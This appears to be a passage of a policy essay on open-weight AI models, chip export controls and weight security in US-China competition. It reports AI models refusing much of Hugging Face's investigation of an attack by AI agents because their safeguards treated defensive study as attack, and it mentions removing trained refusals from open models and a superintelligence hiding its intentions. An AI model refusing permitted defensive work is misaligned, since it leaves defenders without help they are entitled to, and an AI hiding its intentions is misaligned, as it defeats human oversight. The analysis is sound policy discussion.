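The Action Plan gives several reasons to support open models. Start-ups can build on them without depending on one supplier, and a hospital or bank can use them without sending private data to another company. Academic researchers often need a model's weights for their experiments. The plan also says open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become the standard in business and research around the world.

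The July 2026 letter in which companies asked policymakers not to confuse distillation with unlawful copying is mostly about open weights. The copy on Microsoft's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues that American leadership depends on how widely AI spreads through the economy, not on having the single best model. A factory could use a cheap, specialised model for most jobs and pay for a frontier model only when it needed one. Customers would keep control of their data and any improvements they made. The signatories also expect open models to increase competition among sellers of chips, cloud computing and applications.

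They accept that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights, and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outside researchers can find and fix problems in a model they can examine. They want the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, and to base any protections on "real and demonstrated harms".

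The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is their best example. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with Claude Opus and Fable, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards treated studying an attack like launching one. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts that the company then turned to Nvidia's version of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which helped it work out what had happened.

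This shows that strict safeguards can hinder a defender, but not that the defender needs published weights. If Anthropic had offered Mythos 5 to more vetted partners, Hugging Face might have used it instead. But a company under attack may not have time to apply for access, whereas it can download an open model immediately.

Brookings also argues that people abroad will choose the best models they can get, regardless of origin. It compares a ban on Chinese models to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices and reduced choice in the United States while Chinese manufacturers came to dominate markets elsewhere. It expects that users around the world would adopt American models if companies published ones as good as the Chinese models.

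Many American companies already use the Chinese models. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports that 60 per cent of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models in August 2026, most of them Chinese. The figure comes from a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China. The committees warn that OpenRouter's data could greatly understate the use of Chinese models, because it misses companies that run them on their own computers. But it also misses companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the national share could be lower than 60 per cent.

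Price is a large part of the appeal of Chinese open models. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Airbnb told the committees that open models also gave it "full flexibility", while closed ones offered little. An American open model would have to compete on both price and flexibility to replace the Chinese ones.

### Who signed and who did not

According to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), 235 organisations had signed the letter by 2 August. Microsoft's copy now has about 270 names, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and SpaceX, as well as security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic did not sign.

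Many of the signatories have commercial reasons to oppose restrictions. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and that companies such as Replit, which build products on other developers' models, benefit when those models are cheap. She suggests that OpenAI may fear the government deciding which models companies can offer. OpenAI and Google also gave up little by signing, because the letter doesn't call for them to publish their best models.

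Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not address his greatest fear, an authoritarian government with the most powerful AI. The most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army and never published.

He disputed the signatories' claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, and gave biology as an example. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while protecting a population against it would take years even in the best case. He supported mandatory safety tests and thought they should settle such questions.

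If testing showed that a closed model was dangerous, its developer could add classifiers or restrict who used it. Neither measure would work once the weights were published, so a developer planning to release them would probably have to keep them private. That would help Anthropic, which sells closed models, so its position suits its business much as the letter suits Nvidia's. Amodei does point to research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio that might make open models safer.

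### No security after publication

Safety advocates object that publishing a model gives up all the protection that weight security provides. Terrorists who could never have broken into an AI company can download the weights.

The developer of an open model also can't correct a mistake in copies people have already downloaded. If researchers discover a month after release that a closed model can help design a weapon, its developer can block those requests the same day. An open model's developer can publish a safer version, but people who want the dangerous one will keep it. The comparison with open-source software fails here because users install software fixes to protect themselves, whereas a criminal has no reason to install a fix that makes a model refuse to help him. Earlier experiments showed that he can also remove a model's trained refusals cheaply.

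The signatories correctly reply that attackers can breach closed models too, but that is also a reason to improve weight security, and their argument gets weaker as security improves.

Scott Alexander accepts most of the safety objection to open weights but would not campaign for a ban. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), he describes himself as neutral and says most AI safety organisations have stayed quiet. He knows of none that focuses mainly on opposing open weights. He also values open models because only they can truly belong to their users, while users of closed models have to accept whatever rules a company sets.

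He expects criminals to use open models for hacking, perhaps causing billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't think this justifies a ban in advance, because the public would demand action after the first serious attacks, long before hacking made the internet unusable. He thinks campaigning for a ban before then would use up political influence that safety advocates need for dangers that give no warning, such as a hostile superintelligence, which would hide its intentions until it was ready to act.

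Alexander applies the same reasoning to small biological attacks. He notes that the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of non-state bioterrorism incidents is zero. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so an early case might be an anthrax mailing that killed two people instead of one. The government would then panic and ban open models. He admits that there might be no attacks between those two stages, because attacks are so rare and AI is improving so fast.

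A ban after the first attack would stop new American releases, but it couldn't delete the copies people already had. The attacker's model would remain available, and so would any better one published before the ban. Waiting for an attack before banning releases is therefore safe only if those models are still far from enabling a catastrophe and China also stops publishing stronger ones.

On the risk of an AI takeover, Alexander relies on open models being about six months behind closed ones. If the closed models were safe, they could use that time to help people prepare for a dangerous open model. If they weren't, open models would not be the main problem. Six months might also be enough to fix much vulnerable software, but it would be far too short for the defence against an engineered virus that Amodei describes. Alexander's case for waiting is therefore more convincing for hacking than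 for biology.

### A control that open models could lift

American officials faced the same question before Chinese open models became so strong. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published a report on open weights that President Biden had ordered. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government watch for growing risks and prepare to act on them. A year later, the Action Plan gave the same agency the job of encouraging small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

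The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, in January 2025, limiting exports of both chips and weights. The weight limits applied only to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*, that much computing cost about $70 million, and no model had reached the threshold.

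The rule banned exports of those weights to China and the other countries in the most restricted group. In other foreign countries, only companies headquartered in the United States or a close ally could store them, and only in data centres with strict cybersecurity, physical security and staff checks, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. American officials were therefore trying to make weight security a legal requirement, at least for copies outside the United States.

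The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explained that the export controls exempted open-weight models, and that the threshold for closed models rose automatically as open ones advanced. Suppose a model's power is measured by the number of operations used to train it, and a developer releases an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would be exempt, even though it was above the original threshold, while one trained with 4 × 10²⁶ would still need a licence.

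Controls on a closed model could be lifted if a more powerful one was free to download, on the reasoning that nobody would then bother to steal the closed one. This fits the nonproliferation case, since a theft would add little danger, and the national-lead case, since China could download the better model too. The publisher's nationality made no difference, so a Chinese release could lift the controls on an American model.

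But computing operations are a poor measure of what a thief would gain. The best American models could write attacks on the Chrome browser that Kimi K3 could not, although Kimi K3 did nearly as well on some general tests. A rule based on operations might exempt a closed model with a dangerous skill that no open model had. The threshold could also stay too low if a developer with efficient methods published an excellent model that had taken relatively little computing to train.

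The exemption also gave companies a reason to publish their weights, since doing so freed them from the security requirements. American export controls covered weights that a foreign developer trained on American-controlled hardware, unless the developer made them public. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* calls this an "escape hatch" for other countries. Daniel Castro, a technology policy analyst, complained in a statement quoted by TechNewsWorld that controlling closed models but not equivalent open ones created a counterproductive imbalance.

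The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The accompanying guidance dealt with chips and did not replace the controls on weights. The next important restriction on models was the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June 2026, which The Next Web calls the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

Anthropic protested that other models, including GPT-5.5, already had the capability that worried officials. The Next Web compares this to an argument made for open weights a month later, that a restriction takes a capability away only from people who obey it. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic could switch its models off, which the publisher of an open model can't do.

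The administration continued to treat open and closed models differently in August 2026, when it completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers only closed models. During a review of up to 30 days, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log everyone who used it. The framework explicitly states that it does not restrict open models after their release.

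The White House has not explained the exclusion. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that officials may want to encourage American open models, and that a review might achieve little when anyone can remove a published model's safeguards. But removable safeguards are also a reason to test an open model before release, while the developer can still keep it private. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials have told companies they might extend the process to open models.

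Some developers might welcome that. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports a concern that excluding open models could push customers towards closed ones that appear to have government approval.

### Publishing below a threshold, or publishing later

One way to pursue both of the Action Plan's aims is to allow publication of any model below a set level of dangerous capability. Tests would have to measure what a model could do with its refusals removed, because a criminal would use that version. They would also have to cover hacking and biology separately, since a model can be harmless in one and dangerous in the other.

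The threshold could depend on how much a release adds to what people can already download. NTIA took a similar approach when it considered the extra risk of publishing weights. But if a rule allowed any model up to one month ahead of the best public one, six developers publishing in turn could move the public frontier forward by six months without breaking the rule. A fixed limit for the most dangerous capabilities would prevent that, though only for developers who had to obey it.

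Amodei says testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate because it also has reason to fear biological weapons. China's draft export controls already set thresholds for weights, but they use a model's size or its rank among the world's best, which are poor indicators of whether the model could help a terrorist.

A developer could also delay publishing the weights to give defenders time to use the closed version. But an American model would lose much of its appeal if it were already worse than a free Chinese one by the time it was released. In early December, on Raschka's measure, the leading American open model, Ergo, was about twice as far behind the best closed models as the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was.

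The table shows what publication would add at three distances from the frontier, assuming the best Chinese open model stays three months behind.

| American model when published | What criminals gain | What China gains | Could it replace Chinese models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months behind | Little | Little | Unlikely, except where buyers avoid Chinese software |
| Three months behind | Little, unless it has a dangerous skill that Chinese models lack | Little | Possibly, if it is as cheap |
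| At the frontier | Potentially a great deal | Nearly everything it would gain by stealing the weights | Probably |

Publishing a model about as good as the best Chinese one seems the best compromise. Criminals and Chinese companies would gain little they didn't already have, provided the American developer tested for unusual dangerous skills. The compromise would become less stable if American models started to win customers. Chinese developers might respond by publishing newer models, and American companies would have to follow or lose their customers again. Defenders would then have less and less time to prepare.

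Older models are enough for much academic work, so a delay would hurt researchers less than it would hurt companies competing for customers. The exception is safety research on problems that appear only in the newest models. A developer could let selected outsiders study those models' weights on its own premises, though researchers would lose some of the independence that attracts them to open models.

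Delayed release still requires strong weight security. If someone steals the model and posts it online a week after training ends, the planned six months of preparation are lost. So a company that intends to eventually publish everything has the same reason to guard its newest weights as one that never publishes anything.

### Spreading American models or withholding them

China hawks disagree about open models too, partly because they want the American lead for different purposes. Those who want other countries to depend on American technology have reason to support open models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told an interviewer that the administration was "extremely interested" in building American open-source AI and making it the world's preferred choice, according to Tech Brew. In their November report, the two House committees also recommended building up American open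 models, though the select committee had spent April documenting how China obtained American technology.

Other China hawks worry about what China would do with American open-weight models. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that some members of the administration thought China was benefiting from shared American knowledge. In 2024, for example, researchers including some from China's Academy of Military Science described a military chatbot they had built on a Llama 2 model. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta could not take the model back. A hawk who mainly wants military superiority could reasonably oppose any American release that is better than what China has already published.

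At present that would rule out few American open models, because Chinese open models are ahead. The disagreement would become more serious if the Action Plan succeeded and American open models took the lead. Each release would then attract foreign users and help Chinese developers catch up.

Open models may also give Washington less influence than their supporters hope. The companies that signed the letter promise customers independence from any single provider. A foreign government would get that independence as much as an American factory would, and could run a downloaded American model for years even if the United States cut off access to newer ones. The order against Anthropic gave foreign customers a reason to want that protection. The United States might still gain if those customers bought American chips and cloud services, or built their products around American standards.

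The same reasoning makes American dependence on Chinese models less alarming. Hawks fear that Beijing is using cheap models to make American companies dependent on them, according to NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*. Beijing can't switch off a model that Airbnb runs on its own computers. But if China stopped publishing new models, as its draft export controls might allow, American companies would be left with ageing ones and might have to pay much more for replacements. Uren found the committees vague about other security risks, but he took seriously the possibility that cheap Chinese models would drive American developers out of the market.

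The administration has not settled on a response. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition from Chinese AI models". NDTV reported that officials were considering in November whether to make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. Disclosure might embarrass some into switching, but without a competitive American open model, many would have to pay more for a closed one.

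## Chip export controls, a second measure both groups support

Anyone who downloads or steals a model's weights still needs chips to run the model, and a few American companies design most of the best ones. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. China hawks and many safety advocates support both these controls and weight security.

Hawks want the controls to preserve the American lead. On 3 December 2026 the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, at a hearing titled "Protecting America's AI Advantage" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny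 over AI and national security*).

Safety advocates have other reasons. Training a frontier model takes many chips, so limiting chips also limits how many developers can build a dangerous one. Governments could also enforce an agreement on AI more easily if they could count the hardware. Egan (2025) explains in *Global Compute and National Security* that chips suit this kind of policy because, unlike algorithms and know-how, they are physical objects with a narrow supply chain. Her report for the think tank CNAS is about American leadership, but it had support from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much AI safety research. 80,000 Hours, which would accept a slowdown to make AI safe, calls the controls one of the few things that have given the United States more time.

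### Many chips to train a model, far fewer to run it

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the working unit of frontier computing in 2026 is a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, costing three to five billion dollars. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips. For Kimi K3, Moonshot recommends linking 64 or more AI chips. A company that could not get such a cluster could still run, with less than a thousandth as many chips, a model that someone else had trained on one.

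Moonshot recommends 64 chips for serving Kimi K3 efficiently, but the model can run on fewer. Nvidia's competitor AMD (2026) ran it on eight of its own chips, which together had enough memory for the 1.56 terabytes of weights. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a guide to running the model with the vLLM program, describes a setup with two servers of Nvidia's H200 chips. Hyperstack, which rents out AI chips, ran the model for $64 an hour, or about $10,750 a week. A criminal who stole a model of that size could rent a server instead of buying the million dollars' worth of hardware estimated earlier, if a cloud company didn't ask what he was running on it.

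Chip controls therefore do little to stop a small thief. They matter much more for China, which would want to run thousands of copies at once. At 64 chips per installation, a cluster of 100,000 chips would support about 1,560 installations, and a Chinese company could not use those chips to train its next model or test new ideas. By making chips scarce, the controls reduce what China could do with a stolen model. But a theft undoes part of what the controls achieve, because it gives China the result of a training run it might not have had the hardware for.

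A company can also benefit from restricted chips without importing them or stealing anything, by training a model abroad and bringing the weights home. In 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. They had rented about 300 servers full of Nvidia chips, and planned to train a model there and bring its weights back to a Chinese company.

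### How large the American advantage is

As noted earlier, 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, and Parrack estimates about nine times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the two countries together control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI. If these figures are right, China has between 5 and 9 per cent of it.

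The American advantage in making chips is larger. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and the American and Dutch governments have kept it from selling those machines to China since 2019. China also can't make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16 per cent of its AI chips in 2026, and relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the rest.

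China has more AI computing power than its own chip production could provide because it uses many American chips. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Without them, China would have about a third as much, and the American advantage would grow from 16 times to 48 times, which is close to the American advantage in chip production. That is an upper limit on the effect of stricter controls, since China would keep the chips it already has.

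In 2026 Chinese companies legally bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that perform just under the export limit. These cards are normally used for games and design. Smugglers supply other American chips. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on tracking chips, cites an estimate that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in three months of 2025. In October 2026 the authorities arrested the owner of a California server business, who is accused of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore.

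80,000 Hours considers renting to be the largest channel through which Chinese companies get access to advanced chips. ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, and Tencent has a deal to rent chips from the American company Oracle. Most of the rented computing power is in Malaysia and Singapore.

Enforcement can work. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the country began requiring permits to export AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent.

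### The H200 decision

In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, but American companies still used it. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that a Commerce Department rule in January 2026 let officials approve sales case by case and gave the US government 25 per cent of the revenue.

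Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips to China divided Republicans. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, argued that total computing power drives progress in AI, and that the sales would waste a strategic advantage Trump had won in his first term (The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*). Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block such exports. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, endorsed a post that criticized the bill for limiting the president's authority. Mast replied, "You can advise him to sell H200 chips to China if you want ..." (Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026)).

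By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 chips, covering the H200 and a comparable AMD chip. Companies had asked for 3.4 million, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. Tencent got permission for all 150,000 it wanted, while Alibaba got 75,000 of about 950,000. The approvals are known mostly from records that Mast's committee published in November.

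None of the approved chips had shipped by then, and 80,000 Hours says Beijing had told its AI companies to hold off, to protect China's own chip industry. In July a Commerce official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Business Today reports that Nvidia made $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, that would be 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. Nvidia has since stopped the shipments. So far the decision has probably added much less to China's computing power than it would have if all the approved chips had shipped.

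### The November rule on renting

A Commerce Department rule of October 2023 barred companies from sending advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule left unclear whether this covered a data centre in Malaysia that kept the chips and rented out their computing power, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Commerce had also advised that providing computing power as a service was not an export, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

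On 16 November 2026 Commerce released an interim rule to restrict this kind of renting. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies from China or other countries on the same restricted list. That limit is roughly the computing power of 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

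Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work. Officials will consider each application on its merits, so the rule is not a complete ban (The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026)). The rule also formally cancels the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule.

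The table compares these chip counts, assuming each installation of a model like Kimi K3 uses 64 chips. Chips differ in power and memory, so the last column gives only a rough sense of scale.

| Group of chips | Number | Installations it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's recommendation for Kimi K3 | 64 | 1 |
| Limit in the November rule | About 750 | 11 |
| A typical frontier cluster in 2026 | 100,000 | 1,560 |
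| Sales approved for Tencent | 150,000 | 2,340 |
| All sales approved for China by May 2026 | 879,000 | 13,700 |

The limit is low enough to affect anyone renting a cluster to train a frontier model, but a Chinese company could stay below it and still run several copies of a stolen one. It might run more copies by renting from several unconnected data centres. The rule therefore does more to stop Chinese companies from training models abroad than from using stolen ones. The same government had also approved chip sales to Chinese companies totalling more than a thousand times the number the limit allows them to rent without a licence.

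Commerce announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. Commerce now says the 2023 rule already covered renting, contrary to its earlier advice.

### The Nvidia affair and the defence bill

The rule came during a scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer. Megaspeed was already facing allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. In late October The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive, who was close to Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang later acknowledged an affair with her. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the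 espionage allegations unfounded. On 23 November Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on a list that restricts what American firms may sell them.

The scandal strengthened support in Congress for tighter controls. Moolenaar said Nvidia's disregard for national security had "endangered America's lead in the AI race", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Huang told the senators he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said his company had followed the rules.

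Lawmakers want to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, which is a generation newer than the H200. It would also restrict renting them abroad. Lau and colleagues describe the ban as permanent, but Eastland's early December report, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, says it would last at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad. The Match Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China and apply American controls to their companies if negotiations failed.

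The House passed its own version of the defence bill on 22 July, while the Senate was still deadlocked over whether to begin debate (MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). The Senate's version contained all three chip bills. House and Senate leaders then agreed to include them in the final text, and Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December. As of 4 December, negotiators still had to release that text, both chambers had to pass it and Trump had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it can still remove a chip measure at this stage. In 2025, after opposition from Nvidia and the White House, Congress removed the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips.

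### Whether sales would keep China dependent

Huang has argued that Nvidia lost its Chinese market because of export controls, and that selling to China would keep developers there using American technology. The argument suits his business, as 80,000 Hours notes, but people who don't sell chips also make it.

*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026) is by a former congressman who voted in 1998 to restrict satellite exports as strictly as missile exports. He now says foreign manufacturers responded by advertising satellites with no American parts, and the American industry suffered. He expects chip export controls to have the same effect, because customers who have built their software around one company's hardware are hard to win back. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

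The comparison with satellites depends on whether the rival can make the product. Foreign companies could build good satellites without American parts, but China still can't get the machines or memory needed to build the best AI chips in large numbers. A count of Huawei's chips also doesn't show how much computing power they provide. Moolenaar wrote in his letter about the H200 that Huawei's recent gains came from a chip it had obtained illegally through shell companies, and that its next chip would probably be worse because it would have to be made in Chinese factories. Egan quotes Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, as saying that money was never his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

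Beijing's reaction to the H200 decision is also evidence against the dependence argument. When the United States offered good chips, Chinese officials told companies to wait so that they would buy Chinese ones instead. Egan reports that China is putting close to $100 billion into its chip industry through a state fund set up in 2014, well before the current controls. China evidently wants its own chips whatever Washington sells. Someone who agrees with Huang could reply that the controls made this more urgent, and that lifting them in 2025 was too late to change Beijing's mind.

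The claim that American companies need Chinese customers to pay for research is stronger for some companies than others. In the three months to October, H200 sales to China made up about 2.2 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Controls have kept that share low, but Nvidia has grown enormously without those sales. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so the Match Act could cost it much more.

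Dependence would also give Washington little power over chips China already had, since they would keep working after a cut-off. Washington would have to threaten to withhold newer ones. A hawk who supports sales to keep China dependent must therefore be ready to stop them later, and must hope that China hasn't stockpiled many chips by then.

Safety advocates have their own reason to worry about China making its own chips. As long as most of China's computing power comes from American chips, foreign governments can roughly estimate how much it has and might build monitoring into new chips. Both would be harder with chips made in Chinese factories. If export controls pushed China to build a complete chip industry, the controls could gain time now but make a later agreement harder to enforce.

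### Sales to allies and Gulf states

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced an agreement allowing the United Arab Emirates to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The plans included a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Separate deals with Saudi Arabia involved more than $80 billion of investment.

Many hawks have good reason to like such deals, which bring in money, tie rich countries to American technology and leave less room for Huawei. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in return. Egan supports the partnerships but warns that, without adequate safeguards, undemocratic countries with plenty of money and energy could overtake the United States in computing power. She wants frontier training to stay in the United States and its closest allies, with less powerful facilities elsewhere.

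A safety advocate sees half a million chips a year as enough for five frontier clusters. If the Emirates built those clusters, another government could train dangerous models, and an agreement to slow down would need its consent. American companies that ran their best models in Abu Dhabi would also have to guard the weights there. A safety advocate cares less about the country's friendship with Washington than about whether its data centres are secure and open to inspection.

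Controls can also make it harder for the United States to build closer ties with other countries. Egan recommended a special partnership with Brazil for that purpose. The November rule instead added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to a list of countries that need licences for advanced chips, because of the risk that buyers would pass the chips on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report each month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An American cloud company can therefore open a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can.

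### Finding out where a chip is

*5G CATS* points out that the controls regulate chip sales but include no check on where the chips end up. In the smuggling cases it describes, investigators reconstructed the chips' route from shipping and payment records months or years later.

A chip could help by proving roughly where it is. In one simple design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 2,000 kilometres and the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster than light allows. The weak point is the secret key, since anyone who extracted it could answer from somewhere else.

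The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the security mechanisms in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But a few days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software, so that the US government could audit where their processors are. This weakens the claim that tracking may be infeasible, though it doesn't show that the software would stop a determined smuggler.

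Hawks need customer checks as well as a way to tell which country a chip is in. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who backs all three bills, wants a tag on any chip that leaves the United States, "so we can tell what country it goes to". Such a tag could show that a chip was in Singapore, but not that a Chinese company was renting it.

A safety advocate who hopes for an international agreement would want to know how chips are used, including those in American data centres, but the Chip Security Act covers only chips sent abroad. Gekker and colleagues suggest that hardware built to secure a model's weights could also let countries verify promises about how the model is used. China would probably accept such a system only if it trusted the hardware and could check American chips in return, and a hawk would have little reason to allow those checks.

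### What each group would do with the controls

Trump has already used export controls in trade talks. In November 2025, after negotiations with Beijing, the Commerce Department suspended for one year a rule that extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by companies on its restricted lists (Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025)). Hawks who want to preserve the US lead and safety advocates who want to limit dangerous models would both object to giving up chip controls for better terms on ordinary trade.

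Safety advocates and China hawks would disagree about trading chips for safety concessions. Suppose China offered to limit the size of its training runs and admit inspectors if the United States sold it more chips. A safety advocate might accept, provided the inspectors could detect cheating. A hawk would see the sale as giving up an advantage for a promise. China would keep the chips if the deal collapsed, so the safety advocate would want them delivered in small batches. A law banning the sales would prevent the president from trading the controls away for too little, but it would also make this kind of exchange harder to offer.

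Tighter controls could gain considerable time. Parrack's estimates suggested that the speed of AI research grows roughly with the square root of computing power. If having no American chips left China with a third of the computing power expected in 2027, its research would run at about 58 per cent (1/√3) of the speed expected with those chips. If China would otherwise have kept pace with the United States, the gap would grow by about five months a year. This calculation again ignores the chips China already has, and distillation or theft would reduce the effect.

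The three bills regulate only what companies sell abroad, so American developers could use those five months for safety work or keep the larger lead.

Export controls might also speed up American AI development. 80,000 Hours notes that American companies are short of chips, and that Amazon expects to be unable to meet its customers' demand for computing power in 2026 or 2027. If Chinese companies can't buy a chip, an American company will probably buy it. Hawks would see this as a second benefit, but it may be a drawback for safety advocates who want the leading developers to slow down, because those developers could use the extra chips to go faster.

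## Classification, licensing and outside scrutiny of frontier labs

Chip export controls regulate what American companies sell abroad, but protecting weights from China or Russia may also require the government to involve itself in AI companies' work at home, from passing on warnings to running the research itself. A China hawk might welcome deep government control because it would help keep American secrets from Beijing. Safety advocates also want the weights guarded, but many rely on outsiders to notice when a model or its developer has gone wrong, and classifying the research would exclude most of them.

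### What a company can't do alone

An intelligence agency may learn through spying that a foreign service has targeted an AI company or recruited one of its employees, but the company finds out only if the agency tells it. A company also cannot check job applicants against classified records or threaten a foreign government with retaliation. According to RAND's 2024 study, reaching SL5 would probably take help from the national security community.

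Companies also have too little reason to pay for the strongest defences. Brundage points out that a theft the public never hears about could damage national security without hurting the company's finances or reputation, yet the company bears the burden of preventing it. He thinks a company could not accept a measure that halved its speed, or that annoyed its researchers so much that they left for a rival.

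The government can reduce that cost without taking control. Brundage suggests tax credits for chip companies that bring secure hardware to market sooner, and a promise to consider such hardware in future government contracts. Agencies could also warn companies about particular attackers, and government hackers could test their defences by trying to break in.

Mandatory standards, such as the Pentagon minimum that Mahmood proposes, would go further. Somebody would have to inspect the companies, and the inspectors would learn a good deal about how each one builds its models.

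The government could also vet the labs' staff. A security clearance normally requires American citizenship, and Brundage says that requiring clearances for everyone involved in frontier AI is not viable because the companies depend on so many noncitizens. His own plan for protecting weights suggests a narrower rule, requiring clearances only for the few people who can copy the weights or change the systems that guard them. Most foreign researchers could then keep their jobs.

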